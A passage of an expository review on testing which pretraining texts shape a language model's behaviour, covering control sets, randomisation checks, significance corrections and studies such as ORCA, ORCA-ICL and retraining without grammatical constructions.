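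**Length and word frequency.** A random set may still differ from the candidates in sentence length or word frequency. To limit this, Dai and colleagues took each influential sentence, found the ten unused sentences of the same length with the closest average log word frequency, and picked one at random. After matching, the two groups' average frequencies differed by only about 0.02 standard deviations. But two sentences with the same average can contain very different words. One may combine common words with a rare surname, while the other uses moderately rare words throughout. The two groups can also differ in topic or sentence type.

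To test vocabulary more directly, Dai and colleagues used all the words in their test sentences as one BM25 query and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, leaving out direct examples of the grammatical phenomenon. This group is not a strictly matched control, because the influential sentences scored only about half as high on BM25. They scored 1.15 to 1.33 times as high as the matched random sentences. A comparison group with such high overlap is most informative when it fails to reproduce an effect. Dai and colleagues found that the BM25 group mattered less than the influential sentences despite having about twice the overlap, so shared vocabulary can't be the main explanation. If the BM25 group had reproduced the effect, it would have been unclear whether the influential sentences' smaller overlap was enough to do the same.

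Paraphrases and distractors work best together as controls, because a paraphrase keeps the content and changes the words, while a distractor does the reverse. Both are easy to get wrong. A paraphrase may be shorter or clearer than the original, and it usually keeps the names. Someone rewording "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" can replace "was born in" but not "Marie Curie" or "Warsaw". A distractor should be about as long as the candidate texts, so that length can't explain the result. It should also omit the answer rather than contradict it. Training on a text that places Curie's birth in Paris would teach the model a wrong answer, so comparing that text with the original would exaggerate how much the original helped.

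Testing **an unrelated behaviour** helps because the candidates may make the model better at everything, or at any question in a certain format. Han and colleagues wanted to explain learning from examples in the prompt, so they also gave the model the same test questions without examples. This control is well chosen because it keeps the subject and wording of the questions and removes only the ability under study. The second behaviour has to be unrelated, though. Two of the grammatical phenomena that Dai and colleagues studied concern agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those", and 38% of the influential sentences for one were also influential for the other, so an effect on both would not suggest a general improvement. The model also needs room to improve on the control task, and it can hardly do so if it already scores 99%.

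**Held-out queries.** A search that compares gradients picks texts because they should help with particular queries, so any improvement on those queries is partly a result of the selection. Dai and colleagues chose their sentences using 5,826 pairs of test sentences and measured the effect on 18,416 other pairs. This rules out texts that help only with individual test items. However, both groups of pairs use the same templates and limited vocabulary, so a sentence that merely suits a template would help with both. Han and colleagues chose texts using 500 examples of each task, then measured accuracy on the full dataset, which apparently includes those 500. They also tested texts chosen for one task on five other tasks, which avoids this overlap.

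Another useful comparison is between runs with different random seeds, which determine things such as a model's initial parameters or which random texts are drawn. Han and colleagues drew each random set five times. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on a spam-detection task and below 1 on a question-answering task. A gain of 3 points would therefore be unremarkable on the first task but large on the second.

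Seeds are more useful if the researcher pairs the runs. Each of Dai and colleagues' retrained models started from the same initial parameters as one of five original models and read the remaining sentences in the same order. Random variation that affects both models in a pair then partly cancels out when their scores are subtracted. For a phenomenon involving the word "only", accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points after random sentences were removed and 6.9 after influential ones were removed. The difference between the two accuracies had a standard deviation of 4.6, compared with about 8.1 if the runs had been independent. Pairing didn't help with every phenomenon, and since all five original models shared one data order, the experiment can't measure how much that order matters.

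### A worked example

In this invented example, a model answers 60% of a set of held-out questions correctly. Extra training on the candidate set raises its accuracy to 70%. Training on the same number of random texts gives 59%, and training on texts that share the candidates' key words gives 68%.

The gain over the original model is 10 points, but the gain over random texts is 11, because random texts slightly harmed the model. The keyword-matched texts divide this gain into two parts:

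70 − 59 = (68 − 59) + (70 − 68) = 9 + 2

Texts with the same vocabulary reproduce 9 of the 11 points, and 2 remain that might come from the candidates' content. Whether those 2 points are real depends on the noise. Suppose each accuracy is an average over several runs with a standard error of 1 point. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a difference is

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

The 11-point difference is nearly eight standard errors from zero, so the candidates clearly help more than random texts do. The 2-point difference is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 4.8. Effects of zero and 4 points both fit the data, so the experiment doesn't establish whether content matters.

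To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the researcher would need to halve the standard error of each average, which takes about four times as many runs. Pairing could achieve the same with no extra runs. If the paired averages had a correlation of 0.75, the standard error of the difference would fall to √(1 + 1 − 1.5), or about 0.7, and a difference of 2 points would be nearly three standard errors from zero.

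The 9 points may be partly an effect of content, because texts that share the candidates' key words are often about the same subject, and some may state the same facts. If they do, the comparison underestimates the effect of content. The researcher could read a sample of the control texts, or replace them with distractors that definitely lack the facts.

Paraphrases offer another way to test content. Suppose that rewording the candidates, with as few of the original key words as possible, gives an accuracy of 66%. That is 7 points above random texts, or about five standard errors, which is good evidence that something other than the exact vocabulary matters. The keyword effect of 9 points and the paraphrase effect of 7 add up to 16, although the candidates gained only 11. The sum can exceed the total gain because either the words or the content may be enough to teach the model much of what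 it can learn from the set. The 2 points left after subtracting the keyword effect therefore measure what content adds when the words are already there, which can be much less than content achieves by itself.

### Randomising the model

These comparisons all change the texts or the test, but another kind of check changes the model. If a method gives the same explanation for a trained model and an untrained one, the explanation can't depend on anything the trained model learned.

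Adebayo and colleagues devised this check in 2018 for heat maps that mark the important parts of an image. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, applied it to methods that explain a prediction by pointing to similar training examples. They ranked all the training examples by relevance to a test item, first with a trained model and then with one whose parameters were random, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which should be close to zero. They repeated this ten times with 500 test items for small classifiers of images, texts and tables.

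Comparing the inputs directly must fail, as must a BM25 search with a fixed query, because the ranking doesn't involve the model and the correlation is always 1. Similarity across all of a network's hidden layers also failed, with correlations above 0.7 on two of the datasets, presumably because even a random network turns similar inputs into similar internal activity. All five gradient methods passed, as did the distance and the cosine between vectors from the last hidden layer.

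Failing this check doesn't prove that a candidate set is wrong. BM25 found nearly all the true sources in Yu and colleagues' experiments. But a BM25 ranking alone doesn't show what a particular model learned, so a researcher who uses BM25 to find candidates needs an extra-training or removal test to show influence.

Passing the check proves even less, since the rankings from influence functions depended on the model, as they should, and were still poor explanations. Hanawa and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked example belonged to the class the model had predicted. It did 99.6% of the time for the cosine of the gradients, but only 37.2% of the time for influence functions, because a few examples with very large gradients came first for many unrelated test items.

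A method can also pass while relying partly on surface overlap. For the simplest classifier they studied, Hanawa and colleagues show that the cosine between two gradients is a product:

cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are the model's errors on them, meaning its predicted probabilities minus the correct answers. Randomising the weights changes the errors but not the similarity of the inputs, so surface overlap always contributes to this gradient score, however low the correlation between the rankings.

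The correlation covers the whole ranking, while a candidate set comes only from the top. In a corpus of a million documents, the same 20 documents could rank first for both models with little effect on the correlation. A researcher who wants to defend a short list should also compare the two models' short lists directly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends similar checks for all research on models' internal workings. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

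The paper reproduces this mistake with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether many measures of its internal activity correlated with the review being positive. Several correlations looked significant, although the model had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, but it doesn't address the fact that a simple classifier trained on the same activity also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. A random network still gives different words different representations, and a classifier can learn which of them go with positive reviews. The right comparison for a trained model is therefore the accuracy of the same classifier on a random network, not the 50% expected from guessing.

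The paper also lists less drastic alternatives, such as randomising one block of the network, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained checkpoint. To check a candidate set of documents, one could run the same search on the final model and on a checkpoint from before it acquired the behaviour. If both searches return the same documents, they have probably found texts that resemble the query rather than what the model learned in between.

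### Choosing the best of many

A researcher who tries several candidate sets and reports the best will overestimate its effect, because the best result is usually partly luck. If five sets are equally good and their measured effects differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value on average. In the worked example, each average has a standard error of 1 point, so if the candidate set was the best of five, selection could account for more than half of the remaining 2 points. Choosing the best of several search methods, set sizes or stopping points inflates the estimate in the same way.

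Han and colleagues searched for up to five rounds, adding 400 texts in each, and reported the result for whichever number of rounds worked best. They highlighted a result if it was more than one standard deviation above the average for random sets of the same size. A set with no special effect would pass that threshold about one time in six. With five independent chances, it would pass at least once 58% of the time. The actual figure must lie between these, because the five sets overlapped. Choosing the best number of rounds can't explain their largest gains, which were more than four standard deviations, but it makes the small ones hard to interpret.

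The simplest remedy is to fix the rule in advance. Dai and colleagues evaluated each retrained model after the same number of passes through the data as its original, rather than at the point where the difference was largest. When they repeated the analysis with each model's own best checkpoint, and again after all 40 passes, the median extra drop in accuracy stayed at about 12 points. Bots and colleagues recommend also deciding in advance what will count as no effect. For example, a researcher might conclude that vocabulary explains the gain if the interval for the difference between the candidates and the keyword-matched texts lies entirely below 1 point. The interval in the worked example, from −0.8 to 4.8, would not meet that standard, so the result would be inconclusive.

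If the researcher doesn't know the best option in advance, they can choose one using one set of queries and seeds, then measure its effect once on new ones. The luck that helped that option win the first comparison won't carry over to the second.

A permutation test deals with selection by giving the random sets the same opportunities. The researcher draws B random sets, puts each through the whole procedure, including the choice of the best of five stopping points, and counts the number r that do at least as well as the candidates. The p-value is

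p = (r + 1) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that with 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Using 20 sets is feasible for an extra-training test, but a removal test would require training 20 more models for every candidate set. The 275 small models of Dai and colleagues took about 5,700 GPU hours.

They used a paired test that needed less compute. For each of their five original models, they calculated how much more the loss on held-out pairs rose after removing the influential sentences than after removing random ones. If the two kinds of sentence were equally important, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Of the 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs, the observed one gave the highest average, so p = 1/32, or about 0.03. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five models, however large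 the effect.

Running many tests requires a stricter significance threshold. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 in this case. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Dai and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging over all 15 phenomena before running a single test. If they had tested each phenomenon separately with a Bonferroni correction, they would have needed at least nine models per phenomenon for any result to count as significant.

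Epidemiologists sometimes use many negative controls to estimate how far a method's results stray from zero when there is no real effect. Bots and colleagues describe a study that used 37 controls for one question and 67 for another, and judged its main result against the spread of the controls' results instead of a theoretical distribution. A collection of keyword-matched sets could serve the same purpose. This approach reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and it works poorly if the controls don't have the same biases as the main comparison.

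### When matching removes the cause

Matching a control set too closely to the candidates can hide real influence, a problem called over-matching. If a model learned something through certain words in the candidates, a control set that contains the same words may teach it the same thing. The difference between the two sets then disappears, even though the candidates did influence the model.

Choosing controls that share the candidates' key words can hide an effect almost completely, as an example based on the invented functions of Yu and colleagues shows. Suppose 50 documents explain that the function f7 always returns v7, and a researcher picks 25 of them as the candidate set. Because f7 is the most distinctive word in these documents, a search for controls with the same key words will return the other 25. Extra training on either half would teach the model the same fact, so the difference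 would be close to zero. Yu and colleagues faced a related difficulty with their sorting rules. Each rule has its own set of property words, so they could not easily write distractors that shared a rule's vocabulary without teaching the rule, and they left distractors out of that task.

Even matching on word frequency can remove part of the effect being studied. Han and colleagues found that their supportive texts contained more rare words than random ones. If rare words are part of what makes these texts useful, a control with equally rare words would remove some of that effect. If the rare words are only a by-product of the search method, the same control would correct a bias. We can't tell which is true from the data on word frequency alone.

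The choice of control therefore depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that a model learned from the content of certain texts, the control texts should match their vocabulary, because the words alone might explain the effect. This matching is wrong for the weaker claim that the texts influenced the model, since it would discount any influence that came through the words. In the worked example, the comparison with keyword-matched texts leaves the claim about content unproven, but the candidates' support isn't spurious, because the candidates raised accuracy by 11 points more than random texts did. A keyword control that reproduces the effect is evidence that the model is using a shortcut, such as guessing from a name, as it may have done with Alemayehu and Addis Ababa.

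Reporting the effect against several controls, from random texts to closely matched ones, helps more than reporting it against only the strictest. A gain that disappears once length is matched has a different explanation from one that disappears only when the control texts contain the same names. In the second case, the researcher should read the controls to see whether they also state the fact. If they do, a better comparison would keep the name and remove the fact, for example by using a document that includes f7 in a list of functions but never gives its output.

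## What do the studies of supportive pretraining data show?

Some researchers have looked for the pretraining texts behind a whole skill, such as judging film reviews, instead of a single answer. Two early studies, from 2022 and 2023, used gradients to choose small sets of texts, then trained the model further on them to test whether the skill improved. The models are old and small by current standards, and later researchers have tested similar ideas more strictly. Both studies are still good worked examples because their published figures are detailed enough for readers to check which explanations of the gains can be ruled out.

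### How ORCA chooses its examples

Han and Tsvetkov developed ORCA for BERT-large. In pretraining, BERT learned to restore the 15% of tokens that were hidden in passages from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Han and Tsvetkov used this ability for two tasks on which BERT had not been trained. The first was classifying film reviews from the IMDB dataset. They put "It was" and a blank before each review, then compared the probabilities BERT gave to "good" and "bad" for the blank. The second was textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Here they put the blank between the two sentences, and the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "maybe".

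They searched a random 0.5% of the pretraining data. Each hidden token counts as a separate example, so this sample contains 3.9 million examples from about 53,000 passages. ORCA makes its choice in 20 rounds of 100 examples. In the first round, it computes the gradient of the loss on the labelled task data and picks the pretraining examples whose gradients have the highest cosine with it. It then trains a copy of BERT on these examples before starting the next round. In round i, the score of an example d is

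cos(∇L(d; θ₀), ∇L(task; θᵢ₋₁))

where θ₀ stands for the original model and θᵢ₋₁ for the model trained on all the earlier picks. The task gradient therefore changes from round to round and points towards whatever the earlier picks have not yet taught. In a second version, called "no lag", both gradients come from the updated model. Each updated model starts again from θ₀, and the final one trains on all 2,000 picks in batches of 16, which takes 125 updates.

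The final set may contain far fewer than 2,000 different examples, because ORCA can pick the same example in every round. Han and Tsvetkov also searched only 0.5% of the data, so the rest of the corpus probably holds many more examples that would have worked as well. So ORCA can identify a kind of text that helps BERT, but not the particular texts BERT learned from.

### What the chosen examples did for BERT

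The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. Guessing would give 50% on the reviews and 33% on entailment. The last column gives the share of hidden words in each review set that were "good" or "bad".

| Extra training on | Film reviews | Entailment | "Good" or "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.50 | 43.70 | – |
| Random examples | 71.25 | 42.56 | – |
| Nearest neighbours by embedding | 76.55 | 45.15 | 94.8% |
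| ORCA with embeddings instead of gradients | 75.11 | 43.74 | – |
| ORCA, no lag | 84.51 | 45.46 | 90.0% |
| ORCA | 84.33 | 46.06 | 55.9% |

On the film reviews, accuracy with ORCA's set was nearly 11 points higher than the original model's and 13 points higher than with random examples. Most of the gain came early. In one run, accuracy had already reached 81.60% with sets of up to 500 examples, or about 31 updates. The nearest neighbours are a demanding comparison because the nearest-neighbour search also used the correct answers, looking for hidden words whose vectors inside BERT resembled those of the right answer in a review.

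The entailment result is much weaker. ORCA's set beat the neighbours by only 0.9 points, and Han and Tsvetkov don't report how much the five runs varied. The sampling error of an accuracy near 45% on 9,815 test items is about half a point, so the result doesn't clearly favour ORCA.

Gradients do not always outperform embeddings. Jiao and colleagues found that representation similarity could outperform gradient similarity when they selected fine-tuning data for a particular task, and that the ranking of the methods depended on the task.

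### Sentiment or answer words?

ORCA's set might have taught BERT something about sentiment, or it might only have changed how likely BERT is to predict "good" or "bad". A model biased towards one of these words will misclassify many reviews even if it can tell positive ones from negative ones.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let a review's score be log p("good") − log p("bad"), so the model calls the review favourable if the score is positive. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 1 + b for favourable reviews and −1 + b for unfavourable ones, and that there are equally many of each. The number b is the model's lean towards "good". Its accuracy is then

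½[Φ(1 + b) + Φ(1 − b)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With b = 1 the accuracy is 73.9%, and with b = 0 it is 84.1%. Removing the lean would raise accuracy by about as much as ORCA's set did, although the model would be no better at telling the reviews apart. I chose the invented numbers to match BERT's, so they show only that a lean could be large enough to explain the gain.

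Later experiments confirm that such gains occur in real models. In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) left the model, FlanT5, unchanged but multiplied the probability of each answer word by a constant, chosen so that all the answers came up equally often on a set of unlabelled texts. Average accuracy across many prompts and answer words rose from 85.4% to 93.1% on IMDB and from 43.5% to 69.8% on the entailment dataset that Han and Tsvetkov used. However, FlanT5 had been trained on a wide range of tasks, so it may have had more hidden ability than BERT.

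Training can have the same effect within a single update. In *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, He, Long and Roy (2024) trained RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, on one batch of 32 prompts with no meaningful content, such as "An empty sentence. It is about" followed by a blank. They trained it to assign equal probability to all the answer words, and updated only 0.1% of its parameters. The average score on eight classification tasks rose from 44.3 to 54.0, even though these prompts can't have taught RoBERTa anything about the tasks.

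The words in ORCA's set make this explanation plausible for BERT as well. More than half of the hidden words were "good" or "bad", and many others were related words such as "horrible" and "worse". One example, from a passage on genetics, describes a sloppy system as "good enough for bacteria". The passages were also no closer to film reviews than random passages were in most comparisons, according to an automatic measure of topic and style.

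A gradient search may favour such examples because it responds to the form of an answer. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured text, and compared the gradients of the resulting datasets. After correction for noise, the cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format and about zero between versions of the same benchmark in two different kinds of format. The study used question-and-answer examples like those in fine-tuning data, not passages from a pretraining corpus, so it suggests, but doesn't establish, that ORCA is also responding to form.

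Practice with the answer words, regardless of context, can't account for ORCA's advantage. Nearly all the hidden words in the nearest-neighbour set were "good" or "bad", but accuracy rose by only 3 points. The no-lag version of ORCA had almost as many of these words and did as well as the default version, which had far fewer.

But the lean depends on the balance between the two words, not on their total count. A set with 1,000 examples of each word will shift BERT differently from a set with 1,900 of one and 100 of the other, and Han and Tsvetkov don't report the count for each word. ORCA is also well suited to finding the right balance. If the early picks make BERT lean too far towards "bad", it will make more mistakes on favourable reviews, and the next task gradient will lead ORCA to pick more examples of "good". The neighbour search has no such feedback. In their later study, Han and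 colleagues mention that choosing examples in several rounds may prevent a selection tied to only one answer.

Another of Han and Tsvetkov's results fits this explanation. They used 100 labelled reviews per answer to train a short sequence of vectors placed before each prompt, and these vectors could themselves correct a lean toward one answer. With the vectors, BERT's accuracy was 87.83%, and ORCA's set raised it only to 88.10%. On entailment, with 10,000 labelled examples per answer, ORCA's set lowered accuracy from 70.19% to 68.61%, slightly below the result for random examples. These results don't confirm the explanation, because the vectors could also have given BERT information about the tasks, leaving less for ORCA's examples to add.

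The missing comparison is with a control set matched on the answer words and their balance. For each example in which BERT must restore "bad" or "good", one could draw a random passage with the same hidden word, and repeat examples as often as ORCA did. If this set produced the same gain, the passages around the words would not matter. A check requiring less work would be to measure how well the scores rank favourable reviews above unfavourable ones, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. In the invented example, a random favourable review outscores a random unfavourable one 92% of the time, regardless of the lean.

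The experiment also used the same 25,000 labelled reviews to select the data and to measure the gain, so it had no held-out queries. ORCA uses these labels only through 20 averaged gradients, so it probably couldn't adapt much to individual reviews. It could still adapt to the lean, which affects all reviews that share the prompt. Testing new reviews in the same prompt would therefore not rule out re-tuning. A more informative test would also change the answer words, for instance to "great" and "terrible". If BERT had learned more about sentiment, it should improve with those words too.

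### From BERT to in-context learning

In 2023, Han and colleagues adapted the method to study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from solved examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. This ability is harder to trace to its sources because ordinary pretraining texts rarely resemble lists of solved examples. The researchers called the new version ORCA-ICL and applied it to OPT-6.7B.

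They began with 48 classification tasks, kept the 17 on which OPT did at least 10% better with examples in the prompt than without, and chose six of those. Each prompt contained four solved examples for every possible answer, in random order. The search covered 2.5 million texts of 2,048 tokens, about 3% of OPT's pretraining data, and took about a week per task on 32 GPUs.

To save computation, the researchers calculated gradients for groups of four texts and gave every text in a group the same score. A text could therefore enter the set because of the other texts in its group, and as many as three quarters of the "supportive" texts may have contributed nothing.

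The table shows the results for sets chosen and tested on the same task. The random column gives the average and standard deviation of five sets of equal size. The last column gives accuracy without examples in the prompt, before and after training on the chosen texts.

| Task | Chosen texts | Random texts | Gain in standard deviations | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.15 | 75.87 ± 1.64 | 4.4 | 46.82 → 46.83 |
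| News topics | 75.40 | 73.77 ± 0.41 | 4.0 | 46.14 → 44.05 |
| Story coherence | 67.47 | 65.25 ± 1.52 | 1.5 | 50.43 → 51.39 |
| Spam messages | 64.69 | 46.55 ± 4.24 | 4.3 | 44.41 → 43.84 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 66.66 | 66.00 ± 1.41 | 0.5 | 55.84 → 54.90 |
| Checking answers about tweets (TweetQA) | 61.31 | 61.33 ± 0.80 | 0.0 | 50.44 → 50.32 |

Han and colleagues counted a set as effective if it beat the average of five random sets by more than one standard deviation. The sets for four of the six tasks met this threshold. With so few random sets to estimate the average and standard deviation, a sixth random set would pass it about one time in five. Reporting the best of up to five rounds made it even more likely that a set would pass by chance.

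For each of the three largest gains, a random set would do as well as the chosen set about one time in 100, or roughly one time in 20 given five independent tries. Three such results among six tasks would be very unlikely by chance. The gain of 1.5 standard deviations on story coherence could easily have arisen by chance.

Han and colleagues also tested each set on the other five tasks. Of the 36 results in the full table, 20 pass their threshold. If a random set passes one time in five, luck alone would produce about 7 passes. If every result had five independent chances to pass, luck would produce about 25. The number expected from luck lies somewhere in between. Many of the comparisons also share the same random sets, so one unusually low random average could produce several apparent gains. The 20 passes are therefore weak evidence that the chosen texts help in-context learning in general.

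The individual results suggest that some sets are specific to one task. The texts chosen for spam raised accuracy on spam by 18 points over random texts, but did worse than random texts by more than one standard deviation on film reviews, news topics and the sentiment of tweets. If they had improved a general ability to learn from a prompt, they should have helped with these tasks too. The texts chosen for news topics helped more widely, with gains of at least two standard deviations on every task except TweetQA.

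### What the test without examples excludes

Training on the chosen texts hardly changed OPT's accuracy on prompts without examples. On film reviews, for example, it raised that accuracy by 0.01 points over the original model, but when the prompts included examples, it beat training on random texts by more than 7 points. The chosen texts are therefore unlikely to have just made OPT a better classifier, or to have given it a fixed preference for certain answer words, which would show in any prompt.

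However, without examples OPT scored between 44% and 56% on every task, which is close to chance on all of them except news topics, where there are more than two possible answers. OPT may not have recognised the task from the prompt. In that case, it could have become better at judging sentiment without scoring higher on this test, because it wasn't using that ability to answer. The test would rule out more if OPT had scored 65% or 70% without examples.

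Answer words remain a possible explanation, because a prompt with examples can make a model lean towards one answer even when an ordinary prompt does not. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on empty prompts also helped RoBERTa when the prompt contained solved examples, raising its average score from 55.5 to 64.6, although they used a few labelled examples to help decide when to stop this training. Removing a lean can therefore improve what looks like in-context learning. OPT's accuracy on spam was only 45.07% before the extra training, which would be surprising for a well-balanced classifier with two roughly equal classes. Han and colleagues don't report how often OPT gave each answer before and after training, so the cause of the 18-point gain is unclear.

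### What the chosen texts have in common

Both studies also describe the texts in the chosen sets. In the first, Han and Tsvetkov found that 64.1% of the examples for film reviews and 99.0% of those for entailment came from BookCorpus, which supplies only 23.5% of BERT's data. They conclude that BERT relies heavily on BookCorpus. But they also note that "yes" and "maybe" are common in dialogue and rare in encyclopedia articles. A search that favours such answer words will therefore find mostly novels. They also infer what the model relied on from what helps the finished model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns against equating the two, since the examples that most influenced a model need not be the best ones to train it on next.

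In the second study, Han and colleagues compared the chosen texts with random ones in three ways, starting with subject and style. On five of the tasks, the chosen texts were no closer to the task data than random texts were, and on film reviews they were further from it. They take this as a sign that the chosen texts support a general ability to use context, perhaps through induction heads, which are parts of a model that copy earlier patterns.

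The second was word frequency. In most texts, a word's frequency falls with its rank r roughly as r⁻ᵃ. If a is 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one, and if a is 0.9, it occurs about an eighth as often. A lower value of a means rarer words make up more of the text. The chosen texts had a lower average a than random texts on all six tasks. One example from the spam set, an article about a virtual-reality headset, uses unusual terms such as "Odyssey" and "AMOLED" several times.

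The third was the benefit of distant context. Han and colleagues used a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, to measure how much better it predicts a token when it sees more of the preceding text:

gain = log p(token given long context) − log p(token given short context)

If the probability of a token rises from 0.2 with the short context to 0.4 with the long one, the gain is about 0.69. The short context averaged 128 tokens and the long one had up to 1,024. The chosen texts had a lower gain than random ones, although texts that teach a model to use its context might be expected to have a high gain. Han and colleagues suggest that the chosen texts contain distracting passages, so a model must learn which parts of the distant context matter. They admit that a low gain could also mean that the distant context is irrelevant, in which case there is nothing to learn from it.

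These features describe the sets, but they may not be the reason the sets work. The search compares gradients, and texts with rare words may have unusual gradients for reasons unrelated to in-context learning. Rare words may also accompany something else that helps, such as the repetition of names. To check, one could run the same search with deliberately wrong answers in the task data. If it returned texts with the same features, the features would reflect the search method.

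The TweetQA results show that these features are not enough to make a text supportive. The texts chosen for TweetQA also had more rare words and a lower gain from distant context, but they did no better than random texts on TweetQA and passed the one-standard-deviation threshold on only one of the other tasks. Han and colleagues call their analysis correlational and suggest testing it by building training data with these features.

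### Later tests of the features

Research since 2023 has complicated the idea that rare words help in-context learning. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports that exact copies of tokens within a training sequence make in-context learning easier, and that a single copy can be enough. An article that repeats "AMOLED" might therefore help because it repeats the word, not because the word is rare. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off for training distributions with heavy tails, in which unusual cases make up more of the data. Heavier tails help a model identify the task in a prompt but make it generalise less well when training data are limited, so adding rare material would not always help.

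Testing whether a feature matters requires changing it in the training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to do this by adding or removing documents and following the effect through training. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach to pairs of phrases that follow the same pattern within one text, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" followed later by "infant mortality in 2013". Such pairs resemble solved examples of a small task.

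To find them, Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on earlier phrases in a text and measured the change in its prediction of a later phrase:

strength = log p(last word, after the step) − log p(last word, before)

The researchers took the strongest pairs of phrases and replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, which destroyed the pattern. They then continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the altered text and tested them on nine tasks with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Accuracy above chance was on average 51.1% lower than after training on clean text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by only 1.5%.

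Altering only the parallel pairs without repeated wording still reduced accuracy by 37.9%, so copying exact phrases isn't the whole explanation. Altering words that depend on distant context but aren't part of a parallel pair reduced accuracy by 17.5%, so the distance between related words matters less than the shared pattern.

They also fine-tuned each model on 128 examples per task, to separate in-context learning from skill at the tasks. The models trained on text without parallel pairs did about as well as those trained on text with random replacements (62.4% and 62.1% for the largest model). The models trained without parallel pairs could therefore still learn the tasks, but had become worse at learning them from a prompt. This is a better test than giving OPT prompts without examples, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the task unaided.

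This experiment has limits too. Replacing a predictable token with a random one may teach a model to ignore patterns, which is more drastic than leaving those patterns out of its training. The models had already been pretrained on normal text, and the largest had only 1.6 billion parameters. Chen, Zhao and colleagues say it's unclear how parallel structures relate to the rare words found in the earlier study.

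A plausible feature can also fail such a test. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words. In one prompt, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt also gives "zud-or-um" as the word for one big zud, then asks for the word for many big wugs. A model that applies the definitions writes "wug-or-nak", while a model that copies the nearest example writes "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues collected passages that define a term and use it later, which seem a natural source for the ability to apply definitions. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolLM2, on a further billion tokens that included these passages. The model still followed the nearest example, and was no better at producing the right form than after ordinary continued training.

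Artificial documents that define endings and then prompt for them made SmolLM2 prefer the right form. But these documents closely resemble the test, so the result shows that practice works without showing where other models got the ability. OLMo-2-7B began to choose the right form more often than chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, and Yang and colleagues don't identify the texts responsible.

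## What happens when a model is retrained on changed data?

Extra training shows what a finished model can learn from a set of texts, but not whether those texts were necessary for the original model to learn it. Researchers test this by changing the pretraining corpus and training a model from scratch. Many of these experiments concern grammar, because a program can find most examples of a grammatical construction and even small models learn a good deal of grammar.

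### Removing a construction

Sentences that contain a construction are direct evidence that speakers accept it. Indirect evidence is text from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical (Oba and colleagues, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, 2024). Patil and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use indirect evidence. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they deleted the direct evidence from a corpus of Wikipedia sentences and trained new models on what remained. According to Dai and colleagues, the deletions generally did only modest damage. The models must therefore have learned much of this grammar from other sentences, but the experiment couldn't show which ones.

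Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied how models learn a rare construction, "a beautiful five days", which puts "a" before a plural noun and the adjective before the number. It appeared in 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances in their 100-million-word corpus. They counted a model as correct on a test phrase only if it scored the phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", after adjusting for how common the words were. Models trained on the full corpus were correct about 70% of the time, and models trained without any of the 2,448 utterances were still correct 47% of the time.

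Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent 50/50 guesses. A model that scored all five versions at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, but 47% is well above that too. They also considered that their search might have missed some examples, so they simulated 300 misses by replacing 300 of the phrases with a scrambled version. The models hardly got better at the scrambled order.

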